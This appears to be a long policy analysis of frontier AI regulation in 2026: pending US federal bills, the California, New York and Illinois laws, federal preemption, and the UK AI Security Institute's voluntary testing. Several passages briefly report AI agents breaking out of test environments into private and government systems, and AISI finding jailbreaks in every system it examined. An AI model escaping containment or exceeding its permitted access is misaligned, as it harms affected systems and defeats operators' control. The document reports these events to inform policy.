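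The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, with audits and incident reporting that varied with the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally backed the new version. A regulator that can block a dangerous model but has no binding standard for "dangerous" would face the same difficulty as the European Commission, because it would have to argue each case from scratch.

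Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licence, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is a fair description of June 2026, when officials vetted OpenAI's customers. But a licensing law would normally also give developers published criteria and a way to appeal, which they now lack.

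The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and it is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer. Under the draft, evaluators would test models before a company used them in its own work. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight and limit the resources used to develop a model, which would allow it to forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

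The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the draft became law in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, when developers would probably have replaced today's models several times. Until then, the Secretary would make emergency decisions without the evaluators and standards the law is meant to provide.

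None of the three is law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, but Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

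## Several controllers over one firm: US state laws and federal preemption

Congress is still debating its first frontier AI law, but three states have passed their own. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, a think-tank report from October 2026, lists the same three. A company such as OpenAI will soon answer to three state governments as well as the federal government. The Trump administration has been trying to get rid of the state laws and favours *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. This would leave developers with one American rule-maker.

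### Conflict, gaps and backup

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes two accidents that show how shared control can fail. In 2002 two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller told one crew to descend, while their automatic collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They obeyed the controller. The other crew obeyed their own system, which also told them to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

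In the other accident, American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Two controllers aboard a radar plane had divided the airspace between them. The helicopters crossed from one area into the other, and neither controller was directing them at the time.

Conflicting orders caused the first accident and a gap caused the second, but a second controller can also catch what the first one misses. If federal officials decide not to act against a developer, a state can still go to court, as California did in November 2026 when it sued OpenAI over a break-in by the company's AI agents. A second controller adds little protection, however, if it fails for the same reasons as the first.

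### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the bill's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any fine-tuning the developer does later. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model probably isn't covered, because the definition of a developer depends on how much computing power the business itself has used.

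The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow it, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report by the time it releases a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement;
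- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

Smaller frontier developers have to publish only a basic report with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. All developers must report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The last item in the list covers internal deployment, which China's filing rules and the federal executive order of June 2026 do not cover. However, the state receives a summary that the company writes about itself, and SB 53 does not authorize California to test a model or delay its release.

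The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, so a promise that used to be voluntary now has legal force. This also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales could publish nothing about its model and owe no penalty under this provision.

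From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold. The legislature would have to pass any update.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished its law. That version was considerably stricter. It barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

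Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes most of its text from California's SB 53, including both thresholds, so the two states' rules for developers are nearly the same. The original act had instead set a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases, which was the only provision that could have made a release illegal. It also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

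New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes further than California's law in a few places. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated banks' cybersecurity since 2017. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements without new legislation, so New York can respond to a new problem faster than California. Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares.

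A large developer must also file a *disclosure statement*, which gives its owners, addresses and contacts, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete statement from a company that has paid its share, so this is only a filing, unlike China's *bei'an*. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a frontier developer.

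### Audits in Illinois and plans in California

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

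The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, entitles the auditor to unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may redact the audit report before sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass.

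Finding auditors may be difficult. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Two California laws that Newsom recently signed could help, one by setting up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI models and the other by creating a state register of AI auditors.

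California may also go much further. In September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans. The plans revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, which are not yet law, appeared in November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training onwards, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

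### One developer under three laws

Suppose a San Francisco company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans to release a model in March 2028. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations and has customers in all three states. By then all three laws will be fully in force. Latham & Watkins compare them, and the main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
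| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for disclosure statements, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

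The company can use most of its compliance work in all three states. It can write a single framework, although New York's law requires it to explain its methods "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law. It can publish a single report on the new model, with the summaries in machine-readable form for Illinois. It can send the same quarterly summary of internal risks to all three agencies. If it reports incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline, it will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The additional requirements are two disclosure statements, two sets of fees and the Illinois audit.

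If the company breaks its own framework, each state can sue. A first violation could cost up to $3 million in total, and a later one up to $7 million:

$1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million

That is 0.35% of the company's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be 3%, or $60 million. Several violations at once would raise the American total.

The three laws don't require the company to do contradictory things, so a conflict like the one that caused the Überlingen collision is unlikely among the states. A more plausible problem is that no agency analyses the company's summaries, because all three will receive nearly identical ones and each could assume that another has the staff to do it. The laws let the agencies pass on incident reports but don't require them to compare their findings.

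Having three states regulate the same developer also adds less protection than it might seem, because all three use the same compute threshold and rely mainly on what the developer tells them. If a developer found a way to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, or failed to recognise a danger in its own tests, all three states would miss it. The main exception is the Illinois audit, which sends an outsider into the company.

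Real conflict is more likely between a state and the federal government. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a developer's framework ruled out some use of its model and a Pentagon contract required that use, California could not penalise the company for fulfilling the contract. Developers may also redact published documents for national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

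California and New York can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois offers a broader exemption, but only if the federal standard includes comparable audits. The current federal review is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary and concerns access to models before release.

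### Attempts to displace state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Supporters tried that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

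On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the order he complained of "50 discordant" state standards and told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

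On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who both later worked on the FRONTIER Act, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "related to AI development" for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) put it. That phrase describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act fairly well. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

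Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered something in return for preempting state laws. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have been audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats still rejected it within hours. By December, the three leading federal proposals all left stronger state laws in place, making federal law a *floor* that states may exceed rather than the temporary *ceiling* that the Great American AI Act would have set.

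### Why an executive order cannot preempt a state statute

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, the Constitution itself, laws that Congress makes under it, and treaties override conflicting state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct how they use powers they already have, but it cannot create a law that binds California.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to follow an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas because neither a binding treaty nor an act of Congress supported the instruction. Presidents have more power to override state law when they have made an agreement with another country. In 2003 the Court set aside a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it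 interfered with such agreements. The December order is not based on a comparable agreement.

Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. Congress has not given any agency general authority over frontier AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, goes further and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025.

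The order's task force can still ask courts to strike down state laws on existing constitutional grounds. It could argue that a state burdens interstate commerce if its law effectively regulates the whole country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though nearly all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere. A free speech objection might do better. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social networks to report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 also compels companies to publish their views on a disputed subject, though a court might see a risk assessment as closer to a product safety notice.

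Withholding federal money from a state is less certain to work. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but an agency that adds its own condition risks a lawsuit. Even if the courts uphold the condition, the state's law remains in force, and the state can choose to keep it and lose the money.

### The argument for one federal rule

People who want Congress to preempt state laws on frontier AI usually rely on some version of this argument:

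1. Complying with different rules in different states costs developers time and money.
2. Developers sell the same model across the country, so one state's rule affects everyone.
3. Frontier AI affects national security, which is the federal government's responsibility.
4. Congress should therefore set a single rule and stop states from adding to it.

The claim about cost is weak for the three existing laws, because their main burdens fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and only a handful of those train frontier models. Levi and colleagues call the laws part of an "emerging patchwork", while DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. The firm sells compliance advice,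 so it has little reason to understate the work involved. The cost argument is stronger for state laws on matters such as hiring software, which vary more and can affect small companies. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked many of those laws as well.

The market is national, and no developer is going to train a separate model for Illinois, so a strict state can set the terms for people in Ohio who have no vote there. This does little harm at present, because the states impose such similar duties and readers everywhere can use the published reports. A Californian cap on recursive self-improvement could do more harm, because most of the leading American developers are based in the state and the cap could slow research on which the country's position in AI depends. If California adopts the cap, the similarity of state duties will no longer be a good argument against a national rule.

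National security is the best reason for federal control. The National Security Agency can test a model against secret knowledge of real computer systems, which no state agency can do. States also lack the foreign intelligence to judge how advanced Chinese developers are. This is a reason to pass a federal law, but not to remove state laws before one is passed. If the 2025 moratorium had become law, developers would have had no legal duty in the US to publish a safety framework or report on internal use, and only the voluntary federal review would have replaced those duties.

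When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker likewise said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The states aren't opposed to single rules in principle. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and the Illinois act reserves regulation of frontier models to the state.

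A federal law that replaced the state duties with equal or stronger ones would remove some of the backup that state enforcement provides, but it could give one well-staffed regulator real access to models. Whether that is a good trade depends on the regulator. A future administration could neglect the regulator, and the states could not step in because the federal law would bar them from adding their own duties.

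### What the November 2026 elections changed

The Democratic victories make a moratorium on state laws without federal rules very unlikely after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Republicans who want preemption will need Democratic votes, and Democrats will probably demand binding federal duties in return. Trump can veto a bill he thinks goes too far. If neither side gives way, the state laws will remain. The elections also leave the executive order and its task force in place. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

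New York's law and the Illinois disclosure duty will take effect two days before the new Congress begins. By then, developers will have paid much of the cost of complying with the state laws, which weakens the argument that preemption would save them money. Governor Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide whether to give California an emergency shutdown power.

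## Testing without legal powers: the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. It relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose scientists test the most capable models, often before release. AISI can't make a developer do anything. It "is not a regulator", according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

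AISI gets good feedback about frontier models, and its process model is probably among the best any government has. But it has no actuator, meaning it cannot compel developers to do anything, so its warnings have an effect only if a developer or a minister acts on them.

### What AISI tests and how it gets access

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its testers examine whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it might escape its operators' control. In a cyber test, for example, they put an AI agent in a simulated company network and see how far it gets. They also look for *jailbreaks*, tricks that make a model answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. By the end of 2025 AISI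 had tested more than 30 models and had found jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it examined.

AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to a written statement to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million.

AISI needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. In 2025 the UK signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none is legally binding. A developer can therefore refuse access, perhaps because it fears a leak or can't spare the time, or hand over a model only two days before launch. It can also offer only the version that customers will use, even though testers want one without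 safeguards to see the worst the model can do. Most developers have so far agreed to testing, partly because AISI finds flaws that they would rather fix before attackers find them.

On 12 October 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks negotiating with developers and the US government to "retain" AISI's access to models before release. The talks took place partly at the United Nations in New York and partly at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland. By then AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Narayan didn't say whether testing had started before the model's launch. US involvement further weakens this voluntary arrangement. Since June, US agencies have had a role in choosing who sees new models early, so a US developer willing to give AISI access might still need to consult its government.

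### When a test goes badly

AISI first reports a bad result to the developer, usually in private. The developer decides whether to fix the problem, and AISI may test the model again. In 2025, for instance, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways to get round the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons, and OpenAI used some of them to improve the product.

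If the developer disagrees, AISI can go to ministers or publish its findings. Publication is its harshest response, but a company that AISI embarrasses may not provide its next model, which could leave AISI without the information it needs for its work. A regulator with a legal right of access does not face this risk.

AISI can get a warning to the head of government faster than most regulators can. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities might outpace people's ability to control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They added that present safety methods have "significant limitations" (reported in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).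 Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). But he had no statutory power to make a developer slow down, and he responded by calling for international talks.

### The promised AI bill, 2024 to 2026

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. Early in 2025 ministers delayed the bill, reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and by the summer they were planning a larger one that would also cover copyright.

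Starmer left office without introducing the bill. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one peer attributed the hesitation to fear of impeding growth. Heaton (2026) pointed out in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* that there was still no bill in September.

Burnham, Starmer's successor, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run AISI and would have written the bill. Science went to the business department and digital policy to the culture department. The AI minister now works from the Cabinet Office and attends cabinet, and a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. These changes give AI more political weight but spread the officials who would have to draft a law across several departments. At the end of November,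 AISI's website still listed the abolished department as its parent.

Ministers have not ruled out legislation. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that a "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Neither statement commits the government to the bill Labour promised in 2024.

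### What existing regulators could do

Britain's existing regulators have substantial powers over companies that happen to develop AI. Three could act against a frontier developer today.

| Regulator | What it could do | What it would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulator | Demand information, order a company to stop using personal data, fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A breach of data protection law, for example in how the company collected training data |
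| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, or ask a court to block it | A breach of the Online Safety Act, which deals with illegal content and harm to children |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Fine a company up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Misleading claims to consumers, or anti-competitive conduct |

These powers can disrupt an AI company's business. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator used the European law from which Britain's data protection law derives to get ChatGPT taken offline in Italy for about a month. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026 over sexual images people made with the Grok chatbot. British ministers can also block or unwind the purchase of an AI company on national security grounds, much as China did with Manus.

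Suppose, however, that AISI found that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that the developer had used its data lawfully, made no false claims and sold access only to businesses. None of the three regulators would have an obvious reason to act, because no British law makes it an offence to release a model with that ability. If the company had advertised that its model refused such requests, the competition authority might have a case for misleading customers, but this would address the danger only indirectly.

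The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a general AI law and a single independent regulator. According to Heaton, the committee of MPs and peers complained that someone harmed by an AI system may have to try several regulators, none of which is responsible for AI as a whole. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the new regulator to cover the entire AI supply chain. The committee was mainly concerned with people's rights, such as protection from discrimination, so a regulator designed to its specification would not necessarily have the staff to assess a frontier model.

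### The October 2026 measures

In September, Narayan warned Parliament about AI agents acting on their own. Much of his October announcement was about protecting what AI might attack. Two pilot schemes had used frontier models to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code, and the government decided to extend the schemes. Addressing such vulnerabilities reduces the damage a dangerous model can do without requiring anything of its developer.

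The government also began planning for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Officials from AISI, the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre are working on the response. A plan could specify whom to call at a developer and which networks to disconnect, but the developer would still be free to decide whether to switch off its agents.

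Legal duties might come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Narayan said the government would consider how to strengthen the bill against AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, and how organisations could report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. For example, an AI agent might obtain the password to a water company's control system but never use it. Near misses usually outnumber accidents, so a regulator that collects them can spot a weakness before anyone gets hurt. But a water company can report only what it sees on its own network, and any explanation for the agent's behaviour will be in the developer's records.

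On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly. In her view, if an energy company used a foreign model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. She objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause.

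If Smith is right, the amendment would come close to the access law that Labour promised, but only for models that essential services depend on. Its reach will depend heavily on secondary legislation, which ministers have not yet written and plan to consult industry on.

### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* on 18 November 2026. It found ten gaps in the British system:

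1. No definition of acceptable harm or risk
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. Too little control over training, containment and internal use before release
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. No mandatory incident reporting
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
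9. Inadequate liability and redress
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

EU law addresses several of these for general-purpose models, and California requires developers to report incidents and summarise the risks of internal use. The committee does not think one statute would be enough, and suggests combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It insists that government, answerable to Parliament, should decide what risks society accepts, whereas the EU's code of practice lets developers set their own limits.

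#### Access to models

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. A statute could guarantee it, but the wording would matter, because a company could satisfy a law that only required it to "provide access" by giving AISI an ordinary customer account for a week. Useful testing may require a version of the model without safeguards, records of the model's reasoning and enough time to build new tests. The EU's procedure for testing models shows how specific such a rule can be.

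The committee also notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has an American owner but is based in London. If Britain passed a law requiring access to their models, other developers could keep a model out of the country, and the government would have to decide whether it was willing to go without the model.

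#### Internal deployment

A right to test models just before release would not cover earlier internal use, which matters more now that companies use their models to build the next ones, as AISI's letter describes. The committee groups internal use with training and "enforceable containment". *Containment* means keeping a model from reaching systems outside its test environment, for instance by cutting its internet connection and withholding passwords. Every serious developer uses some containment. To make it enforceable, a law would have to let an outsider inspect a company's containment and penalise the company if it was inadequate.

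The committee had reason to worry because AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and got into private systems and other countries' government systems. British inspectors could visit a laboratory in London, but the UK would need the developer's consent or an agreement with the US to inspect a training run in Texas.

#### The power to stop

In October, Narayan told developers, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This is currently only a request. Ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*), and peers wanted an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

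A British order could cut off a hosted model for users in Britain, but the developer could still serve users elsewhere. The order would not reach open-weight models already downloaded, and the committee treats irreversible releases as a separate gap. Suddenly shutting down a model can also be dangerous, for example to patients in hospitals that rely on it. An emergency power would therefore need to provide for essential users and include a way to lift the order once the fault is fixed.

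#### The government's answer so far

Ministers had sent no formal response to the select committee by early December. Governments normally reply within two months, which would be January 2027. The closest they came to a response was on 30 November, when Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency with rapid incident reporting, independent verification, and use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories. Byrne told him that the principles echoed the committee's report. They overlap with it in part, but Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He did not commit the government to a British statute on access or a power to stop.

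### Should AISI stay voluntary?

The case for leaving AISI as it is rests on trust, early access and talent. Engineers will probably discuss an embarrassing flaw more freely with scientists who can't fine their company. If the company expected a legal dispute, it would send lawyers to the meeting. AISI also has to recruit people whom developers want to hire, and some of them would have little interest in enforcement work. The committee itself credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both.

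Smith adds that regulation could deprive Britain of models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so its delays must have other causes, such as data protection law or commercial priorities. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the effect of a law like the AI Act on releases, though the two markets differ in other ways.

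However, the voluntary system is weakest when a test matters most, because a developer that suspects a serious problem shortly before a profitable launch has a reason to keep AISI away, even though it would lose little by sharing a safe model. The need to negotiate for continued access this autumn also suggests that early access is less secure than the system's supporters assume.

Narayan's own comparison supports giving inspectors legal powers. In his October speech he recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate of just four inspectors. He concluded that laws need expert institutions behind them. But those inspectors could also enter a mill without the owner's permission and enforce the rules they found broken, whereas AISI has far more expertise but no right of entry.

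If AISI became the regulator, developers might be less open with it, and it depends on that openness. In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch has a legal right to evidence but does not punish anyone or ground aircraft, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates. Pilots and engineers can talk to investigators whose job is to find causes rather than assign blame. AISI could similarly have a right to test models while a separate body decided whether to restrict them. Developers would know that a bad result might reach the regulator, so they would deal with AISI less informally than they do now. That drawback seems worth accepting, because the government would no longer have to rely on a company's goodwill to find out whether its model was dangerous.

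## What each government is trying to keep safe

If Britain gave AISI a legal right to test models, its staff would still have to decide what to test for. A controller with good information and strong powers can miss a danger that its safety constraint doesn't cover. For example, customs officers who are allowed to open every suitcase but told to look only for fresh fruit could miss forged banknotes, even with more staff and better scanners.

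China's internet regulator, the CAC, can keep a chatbot off the market until it answers political questions acceptably. This does little to protect against chatbots that can hack into a power station, unless officials also block chatbots for that reason.

### Four families of goals

Governments' goals for AI safety fall into four broad families:

- *Political and social order*: no model turns people against the state, spreads panic or undermines public morals.
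- *Rights and consumer protection*: no model discriminates against people, exposes their private data or cheats them.
- *National security*: no enemy or criminal uses a model against the country's essential systems, and no rival obtains its most sensitive technology.
- *Prevention of catastrophe*: no model contributes to harm on a scale from which a society would struggle to recover, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that people can no longer stop.

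The families overlap. An AI attack on an electricity grid is a matter of national security, and it may also be a catastrophe if the power stays off for weeks. But the families differ in how many failures a regulator can tolerate. A chatbot that gives an offensive answer once in a hundred conversations is a nuisance its developer can correct, but a model that helps one person in a million start an epidemic is unacceptable.

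All four governments care to some extent about all four families. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, nearly lists them in one sentence, which calls for timely action against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. The governments differ more in which goals they have turned into tests, duties and penalties.

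### What the rules name as dangers

China's security standard for generative AI mostly serves the first two families, with its long lists of political and discriminatory content.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. This definition is broad enough to include all four families, although the Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

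The Code of Practice narrows the definition by naming four risks that every signatory must assess:

| Risk | What the code means by it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making an attack or accident easier to cause, or more harmful |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
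| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four to China's concern with political content. But the code is about the method and scale of persuasion, so a government's own propaganda campaign could qualify, while China's list is largely about the message. A single essay inciting people to subvert state power would count under China's list even if nobody read it.

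California's SB 53 is the most exact. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
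- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. An AI agent that did the same without supervision would meet California's definition. An agent that stole $100 million from each of 15 exchanges might not, because no single theft would exceed $1 billion, although the total would be the same:

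15 × $100 million = $1.5 billion

A court might treat the thefts as one incident, but the wording is open to dispute. The definition also leaves out slow or scattered harms, such as those from a chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people. These limits are deliberate, because SB 53 covers catastrophes and California has other laws on privacy and consumer protection.

The US federal government's main text on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, is about national security, specifically hacking. Washington also has political aims. Like China, it uses its leverage over developers to influence what chatbots tell people, as Trump's order on "woke AI" shows. But that order applies to government purchases, whereas China's standard applies to services for the public.

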